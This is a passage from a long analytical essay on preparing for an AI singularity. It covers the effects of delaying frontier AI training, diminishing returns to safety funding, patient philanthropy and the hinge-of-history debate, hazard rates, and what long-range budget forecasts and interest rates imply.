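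The AI Futures Project's model suggests that postponing the run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about one-twentieth as long. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is probably so short because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and the postponed run can use the results.

Waiting periods would do more. Anthropic has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that sets the period at 60 to 90 days. The project's median estimates, which assume that the rule applies throughout the explosion, are as follows:

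| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

A rule that applies to every new model can delay progress repeatedly, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. The figures for the longer period also rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

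These estimates cover only time, not what people do with it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to work such as alignment. If they find a better way to detect dangerous goals, that method could matter far more than two or three days. The timing of a delay matters too. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause ending before the critical period may add no time to that period and could even shorten it.

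The invented figures used above are a 20% risk that preparation cuts by a tenth each year. With those figures, a delay of two and a half days would lower the risk by about 1 in 7,000, almost six times what the planner needs. So even a delay that short could be worth $100 million, if people used the time well and rivals did not overtake Anthropic. But nobody has offered the planner such a delay in exchange for money, and a grant would probably have only a small chance of causing one.

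It is also hard to know what would have happened otherwise. In October, Anthropic's share prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay from December, points out that outsiders saw neither the original schedule nor the work that was delayed. The essay accepts that the delay was probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

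The effect on other companies could be larger than the direct effect, in either direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes an earlier statement by Anthropic that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the world lacks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify.

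Amodei is more hopeful that one company's example can influence others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this idea but suspects some candidates name the practice to fit in at Anthropic. He also objects that a company trying to lead the race to superintelligence speeds up its rivals, whatever example it sets on safety.

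### What happens when others join in?

As governments and companies put more money into safety, the planner's $100 million will probably buy less. Suppose every doubling of spending on a problem lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The effect of another $100 million then depends on how much others already spend:

| Existing spending | Reduction in risk from another $100 million |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
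| $1 billion | 1 in 7,300 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 70,000 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 690,000 |

Since the planner needs 1 in 40,000, bed nets become the better choice once others spend more than about $5.7 billion. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November, according to Ortutay. That is about 800 times the planner's budget. Most of that money won't go to safety, but one large company could use up the cheap opportunities if it chose to.

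Returns don't always diminish, though. A plan for checking that companies obey a speed limit is of little use while no government wants a speed limit, but may be very valuable when a legislature is drafting one. An agreement that works only if every major power signs gains more from the last signature than from the first. Averages also hide neglected topics. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that few experts work on space governance, so a donor might reach a large share of them cheaply even if alignment research already had billions in funding. The planner should therefore estimate δ for the next grant on a particular problem, since the average for the whole field could be far too high or too low.

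### Who has any influence?

A typical person has almost no influence over how a singularity turns out, but a contribution may still be worthwhile. Under the table's assumptions, if p is 10% and the field already has $1 billion, a $1,000 donation to safety would save about one life in expectation, compared with 0.2 for bed nets. If the field already had $10 billion, the donation to safety would save only about 0.1 lives, fewer than bed nets. Small donors get roughly the same return per dollar as the planner, but they have less time to find good projects and can't start new ones alone.

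People also have influence through their jobs, some much more than others. Machine learning researchers could refuse as a group to work for companies that cross certain lines. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that researchers would lose most of this power once AI could do their research, because employers would no longer need them and a threat to resign would carry little weight. Investors can withhold money, journalists can expose bad conduct, and voters and customers can favour more responsible politicians and companies. A single customer who switches chatbots changes very little unless many others switch for the same reason and the company finds out why.

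A charity can pay for work that companies have little reason to fund, such as independent testing or the design of treaties, but it can't order a company to accept the tests. For that, the planner depends on governments, which can change the rewards for racing in ways donors can't. Fist and Khan argue in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the United States should take steps now that would let it slow AI research later and would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

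The United States and China have the most influence, since either could undermine an agreement by refusing to join. A country with no leading AI company has much less control over the pace of an intelligence explosion. It can still take part in negotiations over weapons and outer space, and it may have more influence in them now than after one country or company has pulled far ahead.

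## Is it better to act now or to save resources for later?

Instead of spending the $100 million this year, the planner could put it in an investment fund. Whoever runs the fund later would have more money and probably better information. Whether to wait depends partly on whether the present is an unusually good time to act. Philosophers have debated this as the question of whether we live at the "hinge of history", a phrase that comes from Derek Parfit.

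Parfit wrote in 1984 that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and in 2011 he called the present "the hinge of history". This was close to the Time of Perils view, because he thought that if people acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive and could spread through the galaxy. He never fully argued for the claim, and MacAskill later tried to make it precise enough to test.

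MacAskill replaced "importance" with "influentialness", the expected good that a unit of resources can do at a given time if someone spends it directly instead of investing it. Influentialness depends on what people know as well as what they could change. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of politics was highly influential, even if they never tried. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future wasn't highly influential, because they had no way of knowing it. Influentialness also varies between people at the same time, since a farmer in the Central African Republic doesn't have the opportunities open to someone with $100 million.

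### Patient philanthropy

At a return of 5% a year after inflation, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so the planner's fund would reach $1.7 trillion. Some of that growth only keeps pace with a richer world. But if the return exceeds the world economy's growth rate by one percentage point, the fund's share of the economy still rises sevenfold. MacAskill adds that a longtermist loses very little by waiting a few centuries if civilisation may last for billions of years.

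Later trustees may also choose better. Suppose the right use of the money is worth 1 and the wrong use is worth nothing. If the planner has a 60% chance of choosing the right use and a later trustee would have an 80% chance, leaving the choice to the trustee raises the money's expected value from 0.6 to 0.8, even without interest. A donor 200 years ago could not have chosen bed nets, because nobody knew about germs and almost nothing in medicine had a scientific basis.

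The economist Philip Trammell developed these points into a theory of patient philanthropy. A patient giver cares as much about a benefit in 2226 as about the same benefit today. Most people care less about the later benefit, so patient givers can buy it cheaply. Trammell used the example of land in an interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land outright, so a patient buyer can leave the next century to others and get the land from then on for only about 10% of the full price.

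Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, concluded that on standard assumptions patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. The presence of less patient donors often strengthens the case for saving. In the simplest settings studied in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021), patient funders spend nothing early and impatient ones spend nothing late. Trammell reasoned similarly about COVID-19: because most of its damage would fall within a few years, governments and ordinary donors were willing to pay, and patient givers could wait for a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects. A singularity is an obvious candidate, so someone who accepts Trammell's theory might save for decades and then spend heavily as one approaches.

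A fund that waits for centuries can fail in many ways. A war or revolution might destroy it, or its trustees might start serving themselves or follow its founder's wishes too closely. Wiblin and colleagues mention the original charter of the Rhodes Scholarships, which limited them to "white Christian men". In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) raises a different objection. If someone gives $10 billion to poor people today, the recipients can put it in an index fund themselves, and at 7% a year they or their heirs would have about $8.7 trillion in a century. If they would rather spend it now, that is some evidence that the money does them more good now. This is a strong argument against saving for future cash gifts, but a weaker one against saving to prevent an extinction, which would harm many people who can't yet receive cash or state a preference.

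### Two arguments against the hinge

If opportunities today were a million times better than any later ones, it would be better to use resources now than to save them, even for a 17,000-fold gain. MacAskill therefore asked whether we are among the most influential of the astronomically many people who will ever live, and gave two reasons to think we are not.

His first reason is about where to start before looking at the evidence. A common principle holds that you should treat yourself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives. On that basis, the chance that a given Scot is among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If humanity settles just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, with a billion people per century around each for a billion years, a trillion trillion people are still to come. The chance of being among the million most influential is then

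10^6 ÷ 10^24 = 10^−18,

or about the chance of dealing a royal flush three times in a row.

Evidence can justify believing something very unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet people rightly believe the order they see dealt. But MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is more like a pack dealt in perfect order, which should make people suspect that nobody shuffled it. Someone who seems to be living at the hinge of history should likewise suspect a mistake in their reasoning. Li Si, a philosopher in ancient China, made a similar claim when he told the king of Qin that his chance to conquer the other states was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin conquered them, but its dynasty collapsed about 15 years later.

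MacAskill also estimated how strong the evidence would need to be. If only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the starting probability rises to 1 in 100 million. Reaching even 1 in 10 would then require evidence about 10 million times as likely if the hinge claim is true as if it is false. A well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of significance provides a factor of about 3, and the case for the hinge consists of informal arguments.

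MacAskill's second reason is that people have become better at knowing how to do good as knowledge has grown. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, had no idea that an asteroid might end civilisation, and regarded slavery and torture as normal. It would have been better to pass that person's charitable money on to us. The same seems true, to a lesser extent, of people in 1920 and 1970. Scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. If knowledge keeps growing, later people should be able to do even more good with each dollar.

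### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a problem with how MacAskill stated the claim. If we are among the most influential of a trillion trillion people, then a trillion trillion people will live, and humanity is in no danger of dying out soon. Anyone who knew this would have no reason to work on reducing extinction risk. Parfit meant nearly the opposite, since he thought the present was critical because humanity might not survive it.

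The claim makes more sense if it requires only the expected number of future people to be astronomical, since that allows for a serious chance of extinction. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will live later. If N is known, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/N. If N is uncertain, the correct chance is the average of 1/N over all the possibilities, E(1/N). This can be very different from 1/E(N), which is 1 divided by the average of N.

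For example, suppose N is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000,000. The average of N is about 500,000, almost all of it from the larger future, so 1/E(N) is about 1 in 500,000. But if N is 10, the chance is 1 in 10, and that happens half the time, so E(1/N) is about 1 in 20, almost all of it from the smaller future.

Mogensen then supposes a 10% chance that the current generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. In that case N is 7,700, and

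E(1/N) ≥ 0.1 × 1/7,700 = 1 in 77,000.

This is about 13 trillion times higher than 1 in a million trillion. The 10% is an assumption, but even a 1 in 10,000 chance that this generation is the last would give a probability ten billion times higher than MacAskill's.

The reply removes most of the obstacle, but moving from 1 in 77,000 to 1 in 10 still requires evidence about 8,600 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Much of the remaining obstacle comes from asking about individuals rather than generations. If the question is whether this generation is the most influential of those now living or still to come, a 10% chance that it is the last makes the answer at least 10%, because in that case it has no competitors. But the last generation would count as the most influential even if it had no means of saving itself, so the calculation can't show that the planner's money would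 do unusual good today.

Mogensen is also unconvinced by the trend. It depends on the present being more influential than any earlier time, which should seem unlikely too by MacAskill's own sampling rule. It is also surprising because people can affect those who come after them but not those who came before. MacAskill avoids this difficulty by measuring only direct spending. He counts whatever people in 1600 achieved by shaping the opportunities and aims of people in 2000 as investment, and so excludes it.

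That relies heavily on a distinction between investing and direct spending, which MacAskill never draws clearly. He counts using your time to recruit altruists as investment, but he seems to count changing the values of an age, perhaps through religious institutions, as direct spending. It would be natural to define investment as any use of resources for a distant payoff, but this would eliminate the choice between spending and investing, because longtermists nearly always aim at distant payoffs.

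Even with a clear definition, the trend might not favour waiting. Mogensen points out that a planner has to compare spending with investing at the same date, whereas MacAskill compares spending at different dates. Suppose a dollar spent directly did 1 unit of good in 1900 and does 5 now, and the same is true of a dollar invested. Direct spending has become much more effective, but at each date it does exactly as much good as investing.

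The planner can't always separate spending from investing. A grant that trains 50 safety researchers is spending, but it also works like an investment because those researchers may train others. Yudkowsky and colleagues recommended early work for this reason. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. If training researchers brought comparable returns, the planner could do better than the stock market without saving any money.

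### Is this an unusual century?

MacAskill thought the best argument on the other side came from economic growth. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Cold Takes' *This can't go on* reaches a similar result over 8,200 years. Growth near the present rate must therefore end fairly soon by historical standards. While growth is this fast, people are working through possible inventions quickly, so if a few inventions decide humanity's future, they are more likely to appear in a period like this one. MacAskill accepted this but noted that the argument applies to a period of several thousand years, so it gives little reason to prefer this century to the next.

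In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky asks how much evidence someone needs before believing this is the most important century. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, the chance that any one century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

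But Karnofsky doesn't think we should treat this as an average century. For most of the past there were few people and almost no lasting technological progress. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already produced computers and space probes. He finds it reasonable to expect a civilisation that spans the galaxy to begin some time in the next 1,000 centuries, or to give a 10% chance that it begins in the next 100. On either assumption, a given century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for its launch. His own estimate for this century was 15–30%, so he still needed strong evidence to justify an increase by a factor of about 100, though this is far less than MacAskill's factor of 10 million.

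Part of Karnofsky's answer is that people have been trying to build AI for only a few decades. Under a simple rule from probability theory, after n failures in a row and with no other information, the chance of success on the next try is 1 in n + 2. The chance for the next year is therefore 1 in 67 after 65 years of failure, but would be about 1 in 10,000 after 10,000 years. A more elaborate version of this method from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Karnofsky then helped to run, gave a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2100. It used only the time and effort spent on AI so far, and no information about the machines themselves.

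This seems to answer the complaint that the hinge claim is too wild to consider. But the planner is choosing between 2026 and 2036, both in the same century, so showing that this century is the hinge would not settle when to spend. In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) examined six definitions of the hinge and proposed a seventh, and none met all their criteria for a useful one. They concluded that strong action on existential risks doesn't require the present to be the most critical moment in history.

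### How long can the planner wait?

A later time could be more influential than the present and still be a bad time to save resources for, because extinction or lock-in may remove the opportunity to use them before then. MacAskill acknowledged this in a footnote. He left the yearly risk of extinction or lock-in out of influentialness and counted it in the rate at which a giver should discount the future. A planner needs to estimate both that risk and how influential the later time would be.

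Suppose the chance to affect a singularity has a probability x of vanishing in any given year, if it has not vanished already. Statisticians call this a hazard rate. The opportunity might vanish because a singularity has happened, because somebody has locked in a bad outcome, or because a government has seized the fund. After a year at 5%, each dollar has become $1.05, but the planner can use it only with probability 1 − x. Waiting pays if

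1.05 × (1 − x) > 1,

which means that x must be below about 4.8%. The table shows what $100 million is worth in expectation after a wait, measured against $100 million spent now.

| Yearly chance that the opportunity vanishes | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $147 million | $694 million |
| 3% | $120 million | $250 million |
| 4.8% | $100 million | $100 million |
| 10% | $57 million | $5.9 million |
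| 20% | $17 million | $16,000 |

If an opportunity has a constant 4.8% chance of disappearing each year, there is an even chance that it will be gone within about 14 years. So if the annual risk is constant, waiting is better only if the planner thinks the opportunity will probably last beyond about 2040, which is also Ege Erdil's median date for full automation. A planner who accepts Dwarkesh Patel's shorter forecast should spend sooner, and one who agrees with Thorstad can wait longer.

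The hazard probably isn't steady, though, and only the coming year's hazard matters to that year's decision. If the planner knew that a singularity would begin in 2036 and that nothing could close off the opportunity before then, the fund could safely grow until shortly before that date, with the exact timing depending on the project. A grant for testing a finished model might take effect in months, but a programme that trains researchers needs years, so it would have to be funded much earlier.

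The threshold also depends on how the usefulness of a dollar changes over time. If better knowledge makes each dollar 3% more useful every year, waiting is better as long as the hazard is below about 7.5%. If other donors keep taking the best opportunities and each dollar becomes 10% less useful every year, waiting is worse even with no hazard. The growing safety field may now be closer to the second case.

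The planner can also spend some of the fund and keep the rest. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a formula, based on work by the economist Frank Ramsey, for the share of a fund to spend each year:

share = (r × η − r + d) ÷ η.

Here r is the return, d is the discount rate, which includes the hazard, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra spending loses its effect. If each doubling of yearly spending does the same amount of good, η is 1 and the share is d. The planner would then spend about $5 million in the first year with a hazard of 5%, and about $20 million with a hazard of 20%. The table assumes instead that the last dollar does as much good as the first, so the best choice there is to spend either everything or nothing.

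A singularity might make bed nets useless, either by killing the people they protect if it went badly or by eliminating malaria if it went well. Someone who expects a singularity by 2035 therefore has little reason to save money for bed nets in 2050. Expecting a singularity soon is a reason to spend soon, whether on bed nets or on preparing for the singularity, but it isn't enough by itself to choose between them.

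### The wager on early arrival

Planners who don't know when a singularity will come could weight each possible date by its probability. Some people argue that they should give early dates extra weight, even if these are less likely, because effort would make more difference if the singularity came soon. Few people are prepared for an early singularity, so each additional project matters, whereas governments and richer donors will have time to deal with one that is decades away.

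Suppose a singularity has a 20% chance of coming early and an 80% chance of coming late. The planner's money would have a 1 in 500 chance of changing the outcome of an early one, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the outcome of a late one. Overall, a plan aimed at the early date has a 1 in 2,500 chance of changing the outcome, compared with 1 in 12,500 for a plan aimed at the late date. The early plan is therefore five times as likely to make a difference, even though a late singularity is four times as likely to happen.

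A planner who took the wager to its limit would prepare for a singularity next month, when no grant would have time to work. So effort must be most valuable for a singularity at some later date. MacAskill and a co-author tried to find that date in a Forethought note by comparing three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They accept that an early arrival is more neglected and carries a higher risk of AI takeover. But a later one would leave more time to raise money, train people and understand the problem. If the community's resources grew by 10–25% a year, they would be two to six times as large after eight more years.

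They also considered that preventing a takeover is worth more if the world that survives is a good one, which may depend on the date. Each co-author estimated the chances of avoiding an extreme concentration of power, of avoiding other catastrophes, of having people with good enough values in charge, and of those people not going astray, and multiplied them. MacAskill's numbers for 2027 were 80.1%, 98.5%, 16.0% and 34.5%, which give 4.4%.

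| Automation by the end of | MacAskill's estimate | Co-author's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.044 | 0.21 |
| 2035 | 0.068 | 0.27 |
| 2045 | 0.043 | 0.14 |

Both put 2035 highest. They thought a sudden explosion in 2027 would make it easier for a small group to seize power, while by 2045 an authoritarian China would be more likely to lead. On these figures, someone trying to prevent a takeover should focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk then by 30–50% more than in 2035. The note concludes that experienced people who can start work immediately probably meet that condition, but that funders should focus on 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year. For work on making the surviving world better, it tentatively favours even later dates.

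The two columns differ by a factor of three to five, and the co-authors admit that they might have ranked the scenarios differently on another day. Their simpler point is more secure. A planner who bets on an early singularity has to consider what they could have done with more time, as well as how badly it might go.

The wager can also do harm if it fails. A planner who spends everything on 2027 has nothing left for 2035, and an advocate who tells a government to expect a singularity by a certain date may not be listened to again. Work aimed at an early date can still be useful later, since researchers who prepare for 2027 will still know their subject in 2035. This favours projects that would be useful on either date over desperate measures that make sense only if a singularity is near. Karnofsky gives similar advice at the end of Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*,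 calling for vigilance instead of a rush to act and recommending whatever is robustly good now while getting into a better position to act later.

### MacAskill changes his mind

By 2025 MacAskill had moved a long way from his earlier view. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, he compared forecasting from long-run trends, and from how unlikely it is that we live at a crucial moment, with forecasting from the mechanisms driving events. People used the second method in early 2020 when they saw how fast the coronavirus was spreading and concluded that normal life was about to stop. By an informal score he had kept since writing his original argument, that method had done better on the pandemic, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and AI. He wished he had kept the score more formally, and acknowledged that forecasters with the best records did not share many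 of his new views.

An informal score is open to the biases MacAskill once warned about, because successes are easier to remember than failures. His stronger reason is that investment in AI is rising from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one. That can happen only once, so progress should be unusually rapid while it does. This counters the sampling argument with the kind of specific evidence about the present that he had said was missing. The argument from growing knowledge still holds, as long as later people remain free to use what they learn.

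MacAskill estimates in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that the variance in the value of the future, roughly how much is still undecided, will fall by about a third this century. If ten million centuries lie ahead, an equal share for each would be one ten-millionth, so he now gives this century more than three million times that.

Even so, the figure does not justify spending everything now. A fall of a third spread evenly over the rest of the century is about 0.5% a year, far below the 4.8% at which waiting stops being worthwhile. The fall would reach that rate only if it all happened within about eight years. MacAskill does expect the next five to ten years to be unusual, and most of the change could come then. To choose waiting, the planner would also have to believe that a fund set up today could survive an intelligence explosion with its property rights intact, because otherwise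 it could not influence the two-thirds still undecided.

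## Does the prospect make ordinary long-range forecasts useless?

A singularity by mid-century could mean that the world described in projections of pensions, public debt, population or climate for 2070 never exists. Planners would still be mistaken to stop using those projections, even if a singularity were more likely than not.

### Two branches

A forecast that allows for a singularity has two branches. If p is the chance that a singularity happens before the date in question, the average forecast is

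p × (result with a singularity) + (1 − p) × (result without one).

Ordinary long-range forecasts estimate what will happen if there is no singularity. The prospect of a singularity lowers the weight these forecasts should get, but it doesn't make them less accurate for the case they cover. For example, a demographer might estimate how many Italians will be over 80 in 2056, assuming that medicine and society carry on much as they are. The possibility of superintelligence makes that assumption less likely to hold, but the estimate is still as good as it was under that assumption.

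The average itself can mislead. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that makes budget projections for the US Congress, expects federal debt to rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056, according to American Action Forum's *CBO Projects Troubling Long-Term Budget Outlook*. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a singularity comes first and brings so much growth that the debt shrinks to 25% of GDP. The average forecast is then

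0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 175% = 85%.

The debt isn't 85% in either branch, so the fact that this average is lower than today's figure shouldn't reassure anyone. A finance minister who relaxed because of it would gain little if a singularity came, and would end up with a debt even larger than 175% if it didn't. Planners therefore need to look at both branches, and at how much harm a mistake would do in each.

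### What a 3% yearly chance does to a plan

With a hazard rate of 3% a year, the chance that the ordinary world lasts another t years is 0.97^t, which is 86% after five years, roughly 50% at mid-century, and 40% after 30 years. Estimates of the true rate differ widely, so the table also shows a lower and a higher rate.

| Years from now | 1% a year | 3% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 59% |
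| 10 | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| 30 | 74% | 40% | 4% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 0.5% |

A vaccine programme that prevents deaths evenly over the next five years would keep 91% of its expected benefit even if a singularity had a 3% chance of arriving each year and would make the remaining doses useless. The benefit also lasts well beyond those five years, because a child saved today could live another 70. A singularity would shorten that life only if it killed people. If there were a one-in-five chance that it did, the child could still expect about 62 of the 70 years.

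A pension fund has payments due in 30 years, and there is only a 40% chance that the world will still be ordinary then. The fund can't save just 40% of the money, because in an ordinary world its members would get less than half of what it promised. If a singularity kills everyone, the fund owes nothing, and if it makes everyone rich, any shortfall is easy to cover. So the fund's target stays about the same. The fund might reasonably worry more about promising a fixed income for life, though, because a member who retires at 65 would draw 20 years of payments by living to 85, but 55 years by living to 120.

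The plan for the power plant is the most likely to change, since its owners pay at the start and recover their money over decades. Suppose a plant would earn $1 billion a year for 60 years, and investors discount future income at 5% a year. Without a singularity, the plant is worth building at any cost up to $18.9 billion. If there is a 3% chance each year that a singularity will make it worthless, the limit drops to $12 billion, which rules out a $15 billion plant but not a $10 billion one.

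But a singularity might not make the plant worthless, because machines need electricity. If the plant kept earning in half of the futures with a singularity, the limit would rise to about $15.5 billion, and the $15 billion plant would be worth building. Whether to build it therefore depends on both how likely a singularity is and what the plant would earn after one.

The planner's $100 million flood defences fall somewhere in between. If they would save 1,000 lives spread evenly over 50 years, and a singularity would make them useless, the expected number of lives saved drops to about 510. That cut is large, but small compared with the disagreements about how much the same money could do to make a singularity safer.

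### Counting on a windfall

Planners have long hoped that growth will pay off public debts. An essay from the Foundation for American Innovation cites a scenario by the economist Arnold Kling in which output per person in 2025 is more than five times its level two decades earlier. In that case, Kling wrote, the country would pay off its pension and medical debts "the way someone who wins a million-dollar lottery pays off a car loan". Output per person actually grew by about 60% at most, and the debts remain. Kling presented the scenario as one of several possibilities, but a government that had planned on it alone would now be in serious trouble.

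Some of these bills are due soon. The Congressional Budget Office projects that Social Security's retirement trust fund, the main US pension fund, will run out of reserves in 2032, according to a summary by AEI, a Washington think tank. If the chance of a singularity is 3% a year, there is an 83% chance that none will have happened by then.

Officials can still find the prospect of a windfall attractive. The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (August 2025) reported that President Trump's economic team believed in an optimistic AI scenario from CBO and expected an AI productivity miracle to help bring down the debt. Even a real boom might not reduce the debt, because supporting millions of displaced workers could use up much of the extra revenue. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that faster growth from AI could improve the budget if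 the government did nothing about the disruption, but that he neither expected nor recommended inaction.

### Official forecasts

In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025), Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas plotted US output per person from 1870 and extended it to 2050 under several scenarios, including a singularity. One line continues the historical growth of about 1.9% a year. Another rises steeply because machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. A third shows human extinction. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving either extreme much weight. They preferred a scenario in which AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which would make the average American only a few thousand dollars a year richer by 2050.

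The political scientist Sean Richey complained in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that the two extreme lines came from no model, "or even a spreadsheet". He is right, though Wynne and Derr did call the lines hypothetical. For planners, it is a more serious problem that the lines have no probabilities. Nobody can weigh the scenarios without probabilities, so a reader can only ignore the extremes or panic about them.

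CBO's ten-year outlook of February 2026 includes AI but no singularity. It assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, making output 1% higher in 2036 than it would be without AI, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to Quartz, the agency based its estimate on the spread of generative AI applications "currently in production", which seems to leave out the effects of better models. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects overall growth averaging 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. The agency completed its economic forecast in early December 2025, before the AI advances of 2026.

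CBO's figure is at the very bottom of the range that White House economic advisers found when they collected studies of AI's effect on GDP, which put the increase anywhere from 1% to more than 45% (News, *Artificial intelligence could lift GDP between 1% to 45%*, 2026). Elmendorf would assume a bigger boost than CBO does, though he doubts that anybody can know how big.

But CBO may have been too optimistic about the next few years. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026) summarises an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The analysis attributes the recent rise in US productivity growth to companies letting go of workers they had held on to during the pandemic, and finds no sign of a contribution from AI. Every 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth changes the federal deficit by about $300 billion over ten years, and the government could have to borrow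 up to $2.2 trillion more if the recent gains fade. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve Board also judged, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on total productivity had been small so far. Both criticisms of CBO could be right, since AI may have little effect on the budget before a singularity and a very large one afterwards.

Readers can't tell from a modest official forecast whether the forecaster ruled out a singularity or even considered one. CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes, and an unlikely extreme barely changes the middle. The agency gives a two-thirds chance that economic output, before adjusting for inflation, will grow by between 2.7% and 5.1% a year up to 2036. Suppose that range follows a bell curve and covers only futures without explosive growth. Adding a 20% chance of explosive growth would raise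 the middle forecast from 3.9% to only about 4.3%. The average forecast would rise more, to 6.5%, if growth in the explosive case averaged 17% a year.

In April 2026, CBO published four scenarios with different economic assumptions, each of which would increase deficits by between $166 billion and $379 billion over ten years. Even the largest increase is less than 2% of the $24.4 trillion in total deficits that CBO projects for the period. These scenarios are useful tests for an ordinary decade, but a singularity would lie far outside their range.

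The standard long-range scenarios in climate research, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, run to 2100. They differ in population, income and energy use, but none includes a singularity. Some climate forecasts would still hold after one, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it. Guesses about how much people will emit and how well they will adapt are weaker, because superintelligent machines might remove carbon from the air cheaply or build so many factories that energy use rises a hundredfold. Cutting emissions now helps if there is no singularity or if progress disappoints, whereas a plan to build a sea wall in 2075 can wait until people know more.

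A newer kind of forecast covers a much shorter period. At the Anthropic Institute, the AI company's research arm, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by that year. In the extreme case, it does almost half of today's cognitive work and the economy grows by 15% a year. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive, so knowing how fast AI will improve would not settle which economic forecast to believe. A planner who splits the future into two branches therefore still faces most of the uncertainty within one of them.

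### What interest rates should show

Investors make long-range forecasts too, and they lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term interest rates reveal whether investors expect AI to transform the world. By "transformative AI" they mean AI that changes life as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, which covers a singularity but doesn't require one. Their argument uses a standard equation from economics:

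r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation. The first term, ρ (rho), is how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it. The symbol g is growth in consumption, and θ (theta) is how strongly people prefer to spread consumption evenly over time.

If people expect to be much richer later, they have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract money. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If people expect to die, ρ rises instead. If there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year and nothing else changes, someone who lends $10 for a year needs to be promised $20 to break even on average. Expecting either rapid growth or extinction raises real rates, so rates can rise even if investors disagree about which is coming.

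The equation also applies to people saving for a pension. Someone with a θ of 1 who earns no interest and thinks there is a 60% chance that savings will be useless by retirement would plan for a retirement income of 40% of their working income. If many people saved so little, money to lend would become scarce and interest rates would rise.

Rates have not risen that way. At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. In a 2023 post, Chow and colleagues compared that rate with the equation's predictions under various forecasts. They assumed that transformative AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year.

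| Forecast for transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 points |
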